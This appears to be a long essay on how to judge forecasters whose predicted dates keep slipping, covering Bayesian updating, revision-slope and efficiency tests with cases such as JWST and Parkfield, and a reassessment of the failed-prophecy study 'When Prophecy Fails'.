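A forecaster can say "ten years" today and again a decade later without being inconsistent, even if the repetition looks thoughtless, but only if the forecast has a constant hazard rate. The event must have the same 6.7% chance every year, the forecaster must have known that figure from the start, and nothing since can have changed it.

These strong claims fit a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying doesn't change with age. They fit less well when people are working towards the event, because their work should raise the yearly chance, while repeated failure should make the task look harder than it first seemed. The two effects could cancel out, but it would be quite a coincidence if they did so decade after decade.

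Sornette and Knopoff show that a forecaster who doesn't already know the rate, and has to estimate the average interval from past earthquakes, should count the current quiet spell in the estimate. The forecaster should therefore expect a longer wait with every quiet year, even if the true rate never changes.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of an event is either 20% or 2%, and considers the two rates equally likely. The median wait is then a little over eight years. Ten years pass without the event. That had an 11% chance of happening under the high rate and an 82% chance under the low one, so the forecaster should now be about 88% sure that the low rate is correct. The median wait is now 28 years, although the yearly chance never changed. Ord (2023) writes of cases like this in *The Lindy Effect* that "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

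Ord's paper, about the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more, such as books that have stayed in print for centuries, contains a more general version of the two-rate example. If the forecaster starts out thinking that every constant rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the median remaining wait eventually equals the time already spent waiting. After thirty quiet years, this forecaster should say "thirty years" rather than "ten". The wait still lengthens if the true hazard rate is rising, provided that it rises no faster than some power of time, but not if the rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. A forecaster who believes that progress towards an event compounds could appeal to that exception, but then the remaining wait should not keep growing.

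The online edition of Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, reproduces a 2012 passage in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied similar reasoning to AI. They imagined that each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early meeting of AI researchers, someone had tossed a coin of unknown bias to decide whether AI would arrive. If the chance were 10% a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be about 0.3%. If it were 1% or 0.0001% a year, 56 years without AI would be unsurprising. Those years were therefore strong evidence against AI being likely in the next year, but hardly helped to choose between a wait of 200 years and one of two million.

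They offered the coin only as a starting point, to which a forecaster would add other evidence. That evidence matters a great deal for AI, because anyone who has followed the field since 2012 has seen what the systems can do, as well as that AGI has not arrived. The rules here give how far a forecast should move when only time has passed, and other evidence can outweigh that movement in either direction.

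Another, less flattering explanation for a date that stays ten years away is that people tend to leave a probability unchanged. Falk and colleagues asked 61 students about searches and waits that turn up nothing. In one problem, an important letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. As the searcher opens empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises, while the chance that it is in the desk at all falls.

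| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

None of the students got all the numbers right, and only 12 got both directions right. In about two thirds of the answers, students kept one of the two probabilities fixed. One student said of the desk that the chance was "80%, and that's it!" Many seemed to treat the probability as a property of the desk rather than a measure of what they knew. A forecaster who keeps repeating "ten years" could be making the same mistake, and so could an audience that sees any change in the figure as inconsistency.

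The drawer example also shows that a forecaster can be right to say both that an event is more likely next year than it has ever been and that it now looks less likely to happen at all. *Hope Function*, a LessWrong post that introduces the chapter, applies the same model to checking each year for AI and says that it answers a common scoffing criticism of past technology forecasts. That seems right for critics who think that rising urgency and repeated disappointment can't both be reasonable. But the result depends on there being a limited number of drawers. In the chapter's other case, a drunk man keeps trying keys he has already tried, and both probabilities fall together. A forecaster who claims growing urgency therefore needs some reason to think that each year without the event rules out one of a limited number of possible dates.

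### How much each lapse counts

A calibrated forecaster's median date passes without the event half the time, and so does each new median given after that. The probability that *k* medians in a row pass without the event is therefore (1/2)^*k*. For three in a row, this is one in eight, so a good forecaster will sometimes have such a record.

A reader can judge the record by comparing how likely a biased source and a calibrated one are to produce it. Suppose that some sources are biased, so that the dates they call medians lapse nine times in ten, and that the reader starts with a 20% suspicion that this source is one of them. A biased source has a 73% chance of three lapses (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a calibrated one has a 12.5% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 5.8, which moves the reader's odds from 1:4 to about 1.46:1, a 59% suspicion.

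| Medians lapsed in a row | Probability if calibrated | Probability if biased | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion of bias, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 3.2 | 45% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 5.8 | 59% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 66% | 10.5 | 72% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% | 18.9 | 83% |

One lapse is weak evidence that a source is biased, and five are fairly strong evidence. The exact figures depend on how often we assume a biased source's predictions lapse. If they lapse only six times in ten, three lapses raise the probability of bias from 20% to just 30%. A final probability should also account for more than two kinds of source.

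This table covers only lapses, meaning dates that passed without the predicted event. A series of revisions made before the date arrives needs a separate test. Lapses by different forecasters also aren't independent if they were predicting the same event. If twenty people gave 2005 as their median for one event and it did not happen by then, their twenty misses all come from a single outcome and are much weaker evidence than twenty independent misses would be.

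The calculation gives a very different result for a source that names early dates on purpose. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that because AGI could kill everyone, the headline should be the year by which it has a 10% chance of arriving, and puts that year at 2026. This is a reasonable way to decide when precautions should be ready, but it guarantees a record that looks bad. If 2026 ends without AGI, the headline date will look like a miss, even though Colbourn gave that outcome a 90% chance.

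If a forecaster names three dates in a row, each with a 10% chance of being met, all three will lapse 73% of the time even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a biased source's "10%" dates really have a 1% chance. Its three dates would all lapse 97% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1.3, and three lapses raise a 20% suspicion of bias only to 25%. The suspicion would hardly rise further if the biased source were predicting an event that never happens. Even then, it would take 17 lapses to reach the 59% that three lapsed medians produced. A calibrated forecaster who always names the 10% date will see an average of nine dates lapse before one comes true, compared with one for a calibrated forecaster who names medians.

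A source can pass a test of this kind and still not be useful, because the test shows only that its dates don't tend to be too early. In an example from Ord, someone estimates each person's remaining life once for every year the person lives, always setting it equal to the person's current age. Half of these estimates turn out too high and half too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans, yet the method gives a ten-year-old ten more years and an eighty-year-old another eighty. A forecaster who always predicted that the remaining wait would equal the wait so far could achieve the same balance while knowing nothing about the subject.

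### Why every long series consists of failures

A series of predicted dates ends when the event happens, and people discussing postponed predictions then stop mentioning the forecaster. In the case of peak oil, nobody had to issue another date for the United States once its output began to fall after 1970, but forecasters kept issuing dates for the world.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 forecasters, 800 are calibrated and 200 are biased in the way described above. Each forecasts a different event by giving a median date, then a new one if that date passes. After three dates, the event has happened for about 700 of the calibrated forecasters and about 54 of the biased ones. The remaining 246 or so have missed all three dates, and about 100 of them are calibrated.

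"They have been wrong every single time" is true of any person or field still waiting for a predicted event. It follows from the fact that they are still forecasting, so it isn't evidence that they forecast badly.

Of the 246 people still waiting, 146 (59%) are biased, which matches the table. So the calculation already accounts for the selection, as long as the 20% describes forecasters at the time of their first prediction. Readers whose low opinion of forecasters comes from years of watching the ones who keep postponing have already counted the lapses. If they started from that opinion and counted the lapses again, they would judge nearly everyone biased.

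Selection affects the events as well as the forecasters. Easy things happen early and leave the list, so the events people are still waiting for tend to be the hard ones. Ord describes a similar process among objects, where the defective ones fail quickly and leave the sturdier ones behind. In a mixture of radioactive isotopes, the more time has passed, the longer the remaining atoms tend to last from then on, although this isn't true within any single isotope. A long wait is therefore a reason to expect a longer one, even when the forecaster is honest.

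The best correction is to look for finished series of forecasts. Someone who has waited twenty years for one enormous event may also have made smaller forecasts that came true on time, which critics have little reason to collect.

### Whether this excuses everyone

The obvious objection is that these rules would excuse any forecaster. Any late date is the 75th percentile of some distribution, and after a few missed dates a forecaster can always claim to have had a heavy tail in mind.

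The first forecast limits how far the forecaster can later move the date without giving a reason. If someone gave a median of ten years with a standard deviation of three, and ten years pass without the event, the passing of time alone justifies a postponement of about two years. If they instead postpone by another ten years, something else has changed their mind, and they need to say what it was. Checking this requires one extra column in the record, for the old forecast's 75th percentile. When the median date passes without the event, a new date close to the one in that column needs no explanation, but a much later or much earlier one does. A much earlier date would mean that the forecaster had become more hopeful during the wait.

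Moderate earthquakes struck Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average about 22 years apart. According to the US Geological Survey's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993), scientists published a prediction in 1984 and 1985 that the next one would come in a window centred on 1988. They gave a 95% probability that it would happen before January 1993.

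The Parkfield earthquake predicted in 1985 had not come by January 1993, when the prediction's window ended. If the forecast was roughly a bell curve, its standard deviation was about two and a half years, and its new median would have been the autumn of 1993. The earthquake came in 2004. Waiting alone could not have moved the forecast eleven years past the end of its window, so the model behind it must have been wrong. The first lapse was already strong evidence of this. Eight years without an earthquake had about a 5% chance under the prediction and about a 70% chance under a constant hazard rate with the same 22-year average, a likelihood ratio of around 14 to 1 against the prediction. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, add that the 2004 earthquake differed in character from the predicted one and was to be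 expected under a simple null hypothesis.

The stated limit was, if anything, too generous. *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993) points out that it came from a two-sided interval, which reserves part of the 5% for an earthquake before the window opens. By 1985 everyone knew that no such earthquake had happened. Putting the whole 5% at the late end would have given an earlier limit, October 1991. The same note mentions that the forecasters had left out the 1934 earthquake because it did not fit the regular pattern, which probably made the spread look narrower than the record justified. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Santa Cruz had begun to question whether the historical record was long enough. Critics could raise all of these objections because the forecasters had written down a spread.

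A cunning forecaster might respond by stating an enormous spread from the outset. The heavy-tailed forecast in the earlier table, for example, gives a median of ten years and a 10% chance that the event will still not have happened after ninety. But an audience that hears both figures will be less alarmed, or less excited, than one that hears only "ten years". A forecaster who wants the attention that a near date brings can't fairly wait until that date has passed to mention the far tail.

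Sources that never gave a spread can't use the excuse, because nobody can tell whether they had an allowance in mind all along or invented it afterwards. A source that gave a very narrow spread, as Deffeyes did with his 99%, has almost no room for a later date. When a source gave only a date, treating it as a median is fairly charitable. Each lapse then counts as a 50% miss, as in the table of lapses, and the source has to justify every year of postponement with evidence.

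## Testing a series of revised dates

A reader who has recorded several dates from one source can look for a pattern in them. The simplest test uses only the dates, which are all that many sources give. A better test uses the source's repeated estimates of the probability that the event will happen by one fixed date.

### How fast the date recedes

A forecaster's revised dates can be plotted with the day of each prediction on the horizontal axis and the predicted date on the vertical axis. Project managers use the same plot. SAP's *Milestone Trend Analysis (MTA)* describes a version in which a flat line means the project is running to plan, a rising line means delay, and a falling line means the milestone has moved earlier. To compare the estimated dates with the calendar, Oracle's *Milestones Slip Chart* adds a diagonal line where the predicted date is the same as the day the prediction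 was made.

The revision slope, *b*, is the slope of a straight line fitted through the points. It measures how many years later the predicted date moves for each year that passes. If the first prediction was *g* years ahead, the wait shrinks by 1 − *b* years every year, so the fitted line meets the diagonal after *g* ÷ (1 − *b*) years. If the slope is below 1, the date is getting closer, though more slowly than the source promised if the slope is above zero. If the slope is 1, the date recedes as fast as time passes. If it is above 1, the wait grows every year and the lines never meet.

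In 2018 the cartoonist Randall Munroe drew this plot for the James Webb Space Telescope, a successor to Hubble that NASA had been developing since 1996. The fan wiki page explain xkcd's *JWST Delays* lists the planned launch dates behind it, including these:

| Year of the plan | Planned launch | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2007 | 10 |
| 2000 | 2009 | 9 |
| 2003 | 2011 | 8 |
| 2006 | 2014 | 8 |
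| 2008 | 2014 | 6 |
| 2011 | 2018 | 7 |
| 2013 | 2018 | 5 |
| 2017 | 2019 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 3 |

The slope is about two thirds, so the gap between the current date and the predicted date shrinks by about a third of a year each year. The gap was ten years in 1997, so the lines meet after 10 ÷ (1/3), or 30 years, in 2027. Munroe's plot, captioned "Look, at least the slope is less than one," is marked "Late 2026?" because he didn't round the slope.

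The telescope launched on 25 December 2021 (NASA, 2021), nine months after the official date of March 2021. The fitted line correctly indicated that the official date was too early, but it gave a date about five years too late. In 2018, then, a reader would have done better to trust the official schedule, despite its terrible record, than to extend the line.

A straight line drawn through a series of announced launch dates treats a telescope on the drawing board the same as one that is nearly built. In the last five weeks before the James Webb Space Telescope's launch, NASA postponed it three times, by four days, two days and one day. Randall Munroe had joked about this in the hover text of his xkcd comic *JWST Delays*, which begins by noting that delays "should get less likely closer to the launch".

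The other reason is that dividing by 1 − *b* magnifies small errors in the slope. A slope of 0.6 would have put the launch in 2022, almost exactly right, and a slope of 0.75 would have put it in 2037. The choice of years matters just as much. Between 2011 and 2017 the planned date moved by only one year, and a line through those two points meets the diagonal in 2019. But in 2018 the plan slipped by two years.

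A reader of the wiki posted a worse case, eight planned opening dates for Berlin's new airport, announced between 2006 and 2017. They give a slope of 0.94, and the lines meet in about 2056, the predicted opening date. Without the earliest date, the slope is 1.38 and the predicted opening never comes, though the airport actually opened in 2020. More elaborate curves don't necessarily give better predictions. A commenter at NASA Watch, a site about the space agency, remembered a similar plot on an astronomer's door at Berkeley shortly before the Hubble launch. The straight line predicted a launch much later than the advertised date, and a quadratic curve predicted no launch at all.

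A planned date also may not be anyone's best guess. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that by October 2019 the project had used about 76% of the spare time in its schedule. The project was still working towards March 2021 but gave that date only a 12% chance. That estimate was a much better warning than the slope. When a source announces targets, a steep slope may show only that the targets are ambitious.

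A steep slope doesn't prove that a forecaster is doing anything wrong, either. Over ten quiet years, the three forecasts compared earlier would produce average slopes of about 0.2 for the bell curve, 1 for the constant hazard rate and 2 for the heavy tail, so a reader has to judge a slope against the source's own first forecast.

Fitting a line to dates has another weakness because each date starts from the previous one. Suppose a forecaster tossed a coin every January and moved the date one year later for heads or one year earlier for tails. Three heads in a row would raise every later point on the plot, and the result could easily look like a trend. Economists avoid this problem by testing the revisions instead of the dates.

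### Whether one revision predicts the next

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast of a fixed event weakly efficient if its past revisions don't help to predict its later revisions or its final error. The idea is that a forecaster who postpones a date by a year, and can already tell that another postponement will probably follow, should make some of the second postponement now. To test this, fit the equation

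next revision = *a* + *β* × last revision + surprise

to the whole series. If the forecasts are efficient, *β* is zero. A positive *β* means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative one means that forecasters tend to take them back. The constant *a* matters too, because someone who adds exactly one year every January is perfectly predictable even though the revisions never vary enough to show a correlation.

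Suppose new evidence justifies moving a date from 2030 to 2034, but the forecaster makes only half of the outstanding change each year. The date moves to 2032, then 2033, then mid-2033. Each revision is half the one before, so *β* is 0.5. After the first revision, a reader who knew *β* could calculate the remaining change by multiplying that revision by *β* ÷ (1 − *β*). This gives another two years, for a final date of 2034.

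Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of the 51 tests found a positive correlation. The results weren't independent, since forecasters of the economy all read the same news, but luck is unlikely to explain so many positive results. They suggest that these forecasters responded to news too slowly.

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had earlier found the same slowness in about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 by four major forecasters and in their consensus. The pattern was consistent with forecasters disliking large, rapid changes because they fear looking inconsistent. The snow experiment suggests that this fear is reasonable.

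An honest forecaster who is slow to revise can produce a run of small postponements, and in that case the right response is to expect a date even later than the forecaster's latest one. If such a forecaster keeps moving the date earlier, the right response is to expect an even earlier date.

Later studies have more mixed results. Franses, Chang and McAleer (2011), in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions*, collected estimates of *β* that mostly lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The average was about 0.40 for the US Department of Agriculture's forecasts of the corn crop and −0.41 for a British institute's forecasts of GDP. They warn that the usual calculations probably reject efficiency too often, because many of the studies use biased margins of error.

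In one firm's monthly survey of economic growth forecasts, the average forecast had a *β* of roughly 0.3, while individual forecasters in the largest economies had a *β* of about 0.09. One likely explanation is that people update at different times. If a third of a panel responds to a piece of news each month, the average moves for three months even though each person revises only once. A slow average is therefore weak evidence that any particular forecaster is slow.

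A negative *β* doesn't identify the forecaster's fault either. Random error can produce one, although it is usually interpreted as overreaction followed by correction. Suppose someone always believes the date is 2035 but adds a random error each time they state it. An error that makes one date too late adds to the revision before it and subtracts from the revision after it, which pushes *β* to −0.5. Franses and colleagues show that several other mixtures of calculation and intuition also give negative values.

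This sort of noise appears in practice. The LessWrong post *is metaculus slow to update* tested about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where many people post probabilities. The author expected momentum but found that the median forecast tended to fall the day after it rose. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum, perhaps 0.1, but the author admitted torturing the data to find it. Even a real pattern can be hard to use. Croushore (2025), in *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, looked for cases where forecasters had not fully used information about monetary policy, and found that such lapses were hard to exploit in real time.

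The main obstacle to testing dated predictions is that each series is so short. Five dates give four revisions, and so only three pairs of consecutive revisions to compare. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling short series about different events into one test. Distinguishing a correlation of one third from zero takes roughly 36 pairs, or twelve series of five dates each. Joutz, Clements and Stekler (2007), in *An evaluation of the forecasts of the federal reserve*, used a related method, pooling forecasts made at different times before the event. They found that the US central bank smoothed its inflation forecasts between 1974 and 1997.

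Pooling works best for one forecaster who has predicted dates for many unrelated events, because forecasters predicting the same event all revise their dates in response to the same news. Pooling several forecasters also gives only a group average, so one very slow forecaster among eleven good ones could go unnoticed.

### Why medians can drift

Weak efficiency applies to expected values. The expected date of an event is the average of all the dates on which it might happen, weighted by probability. Most people who name a date give a median or a mode instead, and a sound forecaster's median can drift later on average.

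Take the constant hazard rate with a median wait of ten years. Over the next year the event has a 6.7% chance of happening, which would replace the predicted date with one about nine and a half years earlier. Otherwise the median moves a year later. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

0.933 × 1 − 0.067 × 9.5 ≈ 0.3 years.

The median therefore moves later by an average of three or four months a year, even counting the cases where the event happens. The expected date is later than the median, at 14.4 years away, because a few very long waits raise the mean. It also moves a year later after a quiet year, but it moves about 13.9 years earlier if the event happens, and these changes cancel out on average.

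Asking forecasters for expected dates instead often fails. If there is any chance that the event will never happen, it has no average date. The heavy-tailed forecast has no finite average either, even though the event is certain to happen eventually under that forecast. When the average does exist, it can depend on the forecaster's views about the distant future, which they have probably thought about least.

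### The probability by a fixed date

A better approach is to choose one date, such as the end of 2035, and keep asking for the probability that the event will happen by then. Two forecasters might both move their medians from 2035 to 2037, while one lowers the probability for 2035 from 50% to 45% and the other lowers it to 20%. The medians alone wouldn't show that the first forecaster has barely changed their mind. A fixed-date probability also accounts for the possibility that the event never happens, which counts as not happening by that date.

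If a source's probability that an event will happen by a fixed date is sound, the source should expect that probability to stay the same on average as new information arrives. Someone who says 60% today but expects to say 50% on average next year already has reason to say 50%, and is ignoring something they know by saying 60%.

This rule is about the average, so the most likely direction can still be obvious in advance. One commenter on the Metaculus post imagined rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and asking whether a zero would come up. The probability starts at 65%. After the first roll, there is a 90% chance that it falls to 61% and a 10% chance that it jumps to 100%, and the weighted average of the two is still 65%. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, explains that questions about whether something will happen by a deadline typically combine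 a likely small fall with an unlikely large rise, which is why good forecasting sites show so many steady declines. Five falls in a row are therefore not enough alone to show that a forecaster made a mistake.

Another test measures how much the probability moves. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines two quantities for a probability *p* that changes over time.

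- Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*.
- Uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Its reduction is the starting value minus the final value.

For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals expected reduction of uncertainty. If a probability changes from *p* to *q*, movement minus reduction equals (2*p* − 1) × (*p* − *q*). The forecaster already knows the first factor, and the second averages zero because *p* has no predictable drift, so the product also averages zero. Someone who keeps changing their mind should therefore, on average, become more certain. If their probability swings back and forth for years and ends up near 50%, they have probably been reacting to noise.

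Suppose a source gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and finally 0, when the deadline passes without the event. Each change is 0.15, so the movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 4 × 0.15², or 0.09. The uncertainty falls from 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24, to zero. The movement is less than half of the reduction in uncertainty, which suggests that the source gave up its belief too slowly.

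But the equality holds only on average across all possible outcomes, and the reader has seen only one of them. Suppose a sound forecaster assumes a constant hazard rate and initially gives the event a 60% chance, with four periods left. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| What happens | Chance | Probabilities given | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in period 1 | 20% | 0.60, 1 | 0.16 |
| Event in period 2 | 16% | 0.60, 0.50, 1 | 0.26 |
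| Event in period 3 | 13% | 0.60, 0.50, 0.37, 1 | 0.43 |
| Event in period 4 | 10% | 0.60, 0.50, 0.37, 0.20, 1 | 0.69 |
| No event | 40% | 0.60, 0.50, 0.37, 0.20, 0 | 0.10 |

The average movement, weighted by the chances, is 0.24, as it should be. The large movements all occur on paths where the event happens, because the probability then jumps. If the event doesn't happen, the probability falls smoothly and the movement is 0.10, almost the same as the suspicious-looking source's 0.09. This flawless forecaster has a 40% chance of producing that path.

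Augenblick and Rabin prove that too little movement in a single series never rules out sound updating. Their example is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he never makes one, a sound observer's probability that he will win rises slightly each day, and the total movement is close to zero.

Too much movement can count against a forecaster even in a single series. If a sound forecaster starts at 50%, there is less than a 5% chance that total movement, measured as the sum of the squared changes in probability, will exceed about 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% would be enough to exceed it. Few public forecasters give that many figures for one event, so this test will usually catch only the very erratic ones.

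To detect too little movement, a reader needs many questions, including some where the event happened. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their ordinary statistical test only when total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 60% has an expected movement of 0.24, so reaching 3 would take about thirteen such questions. Questions that start at 5% are expected to move much less, so more than sixty would be needed. The questions should also be about separate events.

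On this test, 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 showed about 20% more movement than reduction of uncertainty. They changed their minds too much, whereas most of the economic forecasters Nordhaus tested changed theirs too gradually. Neither fault is common enough to assume in a new source without checking.

Noise can also distort this test. If a forecaster's stated probability has a random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each new statement adds about 0.005 to the expected movement. Monthly statements over four years would add 0.24, which equals the total expected movement for a question that starts at 60%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both this test and a no-drift test to AI agents, notes that with noisy readings both tests would classify a rational agent as overreacting.

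Taking fewer readings reduces the problem. The equality between movement and reduction still holds when a sound forecaster's probabilities are read only once a year, and four yearly readings would add just 0.02 of noise. It also helps to ask about two or three dates from the outset, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060, because the answer for each date is settled once it passes, and a later date added then has no earlier figures for comparison.

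## Failed prophecies and what believers did next

Most of these tests need stated probabilities, which religious prophets almost never give. Even so, people who distrust a forecaster who keeps moving the date often compare the forecaster to a doomsday group. They usually have in mind the psychological claim that believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing more strongly and looking for converts. That claim comes mainly from one book about one small group, and archival work published in 2025 has seriously undermined it.

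### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin was a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, who believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages, a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health centre, and his wife Lillian. Laughead sent out press releases, and a Chicago newspaper ran a story. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, saw it and joined the group to test a theory. Several paid observers joined with them, all pretending to believe.

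The first saucer was due before 18 December and did not come. Over the following nights Martin told people more than once to rush out to the back garden to meet one. Early on the 21st, with no saucer and no flood, she wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members, who had turned most reporters away until then, took this news to the press themselves. They also announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve and hoped the aliens would come for them then, but none did.

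A careful record would list the rescue and the flood in separate rows, because Martin postponed the rescue several times but never gave the flood a new date. The new message described the flood's failure to arrive as a success.

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) lists five conditions under which believers should hold on after a failure. They must hold the belief with conviction, have acted on it in ways they can't easily undo, and have support from fellow believers. The belief must also be definite enough for events to refute, and the believers must notice the refutation. Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance. Someone who has given up a job because of a predicted flood can't easily deny that the streets are dry, so it is easier to reduce the discomfort by finding an explanation and then convincing other people of it. The three psychologists reported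 that Martin's group did this, and that it had shunned converts before the failure but sought them afterwards. They thought the same process might explain the rise of Christianity.

### The archives

That argument depends on the group having done little to promote its beliefs until the prophecy failed. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with flying-saucer magazines of the time, and found that the group had been promoting its beliefs all along. In April 1954 Martin was already writing down what she took to be instructions from aliens to look for followers. In September the magazine *Roundhouse* printed Laughead's announcement of the prophecy, with a promise of further messages and a book, although the psychologists wrote that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received the announcement had published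 it. Martin also complained that the local police were watching her because of her work with high school students.

Two visits to Martin's house show the problem. In early December, Martin and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a salesman of cemetery plots. On 18 December, an air force sergeant visited and heard about it for an hour and a half. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a period with hardly any recruiting, but the sergeant's as an example of the recruiting drive.

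Kelly's evidence on this point is uneven. Some of the most vivid notes date from 18 and 19 December, when Riecken wrote that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing" and the observers saw Martin handing callers over to "lieutenants". The saucers had already failed to arrive once when predicted, so a defender of the book can argue that this activity followed a failure. The spring messages and the magazine articles are much harder to explain that way.

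The group then fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found no leader and no recruiting. A few days later Martin still insisted that aliens had hidden among the onlookers on Christmas Eve, but one young follower said the younger people felt let down. In 1955 Martin told the editor of *The Saucerian*, a magazine about flying saucers, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Laughead suggested to him that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She channelled messages for the rest of her life under the name Sister Thedra and attracted new followers, who filled 24 volumes with her teachings. The volumes contain no defence of the flood prediction or the message that cancelled it.

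Kelly's claim that she recanted is a little strong. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* calls the reality more nuanced than an admission of error. She had sent people into the garden to meet a saucer and later denied having expected one, rewriting her prediction much as Harold Camping did with his invisible judgment day. But she had plainly stopped defending the original prediction. The psychologists' book, published the following year, described her faith and the Laugheads' as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

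The researchers also helped to produce the behaviour that they reported. Riecken, a psychologist, had become "Brother Henry", a spiritual authority whom Martin called "the favorite son of the Most God". In the early hours of 21 December, Martin tried out a first explanation for the missing saucer. Riecken mocked it and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead answered with a speech that later became key evidence for the theory: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened up, according to Festinger's notes, and began writing a second explanation, the message that called off the flood.

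The observers interfered in other ways. One of them, Liz Williams, won over the Laugheads with an invented dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and Martin took the story as independent confirmation of her prophecy. Williams later faked messages from aliens for another member. When a university psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the visitor to stop investigating. By The Debrief's count, the authors and their paid observers made up a third of the small group, so nobody can say what it would have done without them.

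### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed narrow. He wished Kelly had paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers in general after the prophecy failed. He also thought the study's flaws damaged the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes.

Kelly had partly answered the first point. The 1956 book counted the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return by 1844, as people whose belief had failed, without suggesting that they should have given up Christianity. By the same standard, continuing to believe in saucers doesn't count as continuing to believe in Martin's flood. This seems right for judging what happened to one prediction, but Gulyas's point matters more to somebody deciding whether to trust the same people next time. The book says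 that the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955, on the word of a different medium. If so, they were still in the habit of believing such predictions after giving up on the first one.

A commenter in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* suspected Kelly of exaggerating the gap between the book and reality, but admitted to having read neither the book nor the unsealed papers. The same commenter saw little evidence for Kelly's most serious charge, that the authors knew their main claims were false. The best evidence for it is probably the story of a sealed box of Martin's prophecies. In the book, a believer named Mark has the box and won't open it even to get his own documents back, which the authors present as an example of faith surviving a failed prophecy. According to the researchers' notes, Riecken had put a magical "Seal of Protection" on the box himself and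 given the box to one of the paid observers. If Kelly has read the notes correctly, this is hard to explain as an honest mistake, but it is only one episode and doesn't show what the authors believed about the group as a whole.

Festinger's later account also conflicts with *When Prophecy Fails*. In the 1956 book, he and his colleagues counted 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed and eighteen could "hardly be called members". A year later, he described a group of 25 to 30 who "believed completely".

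The dissonance researcher Eddie Harmon-Jones has defended the theory in Psychology Today's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*. He replies that the theory never predicted belief would always grow stronger after a failure, or stay strong forever, and that thousands of later experiments support it. His first point is fair to the 1956 book, which did list conditions. But the book presented Martin's group as meeting those conditions and behaving as predicted. If the group dissolved, the case is no longer evidence for the theory, even if it doesn't refute it.

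### The laboratory evidence

The theory has also been tested in experiments, and the largest of them gave a mixed result. Researchers usually have people argue for something they oppose, then measure whether their opinions have changed. The theory predicts that opinions will change most when people feel free to refuse, because someone who was only following instructions has an excuse for the inconsistency and so feels less pressure to resolve it.

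For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most laboratories told students that their university was considering raising tuition fees. Some students had to write arguments for the rise. Others received the same request with a reminder that they could refuse, and a control group wrote about other policies.

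| What students wrote | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Average shift towards the unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 4.4 | 0.97 |
| Suggestions about other policies | 6.9 | 0.47 |

Students felt freer after the reminder, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. The 1983 experiment that the team adapted had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 in the new study.

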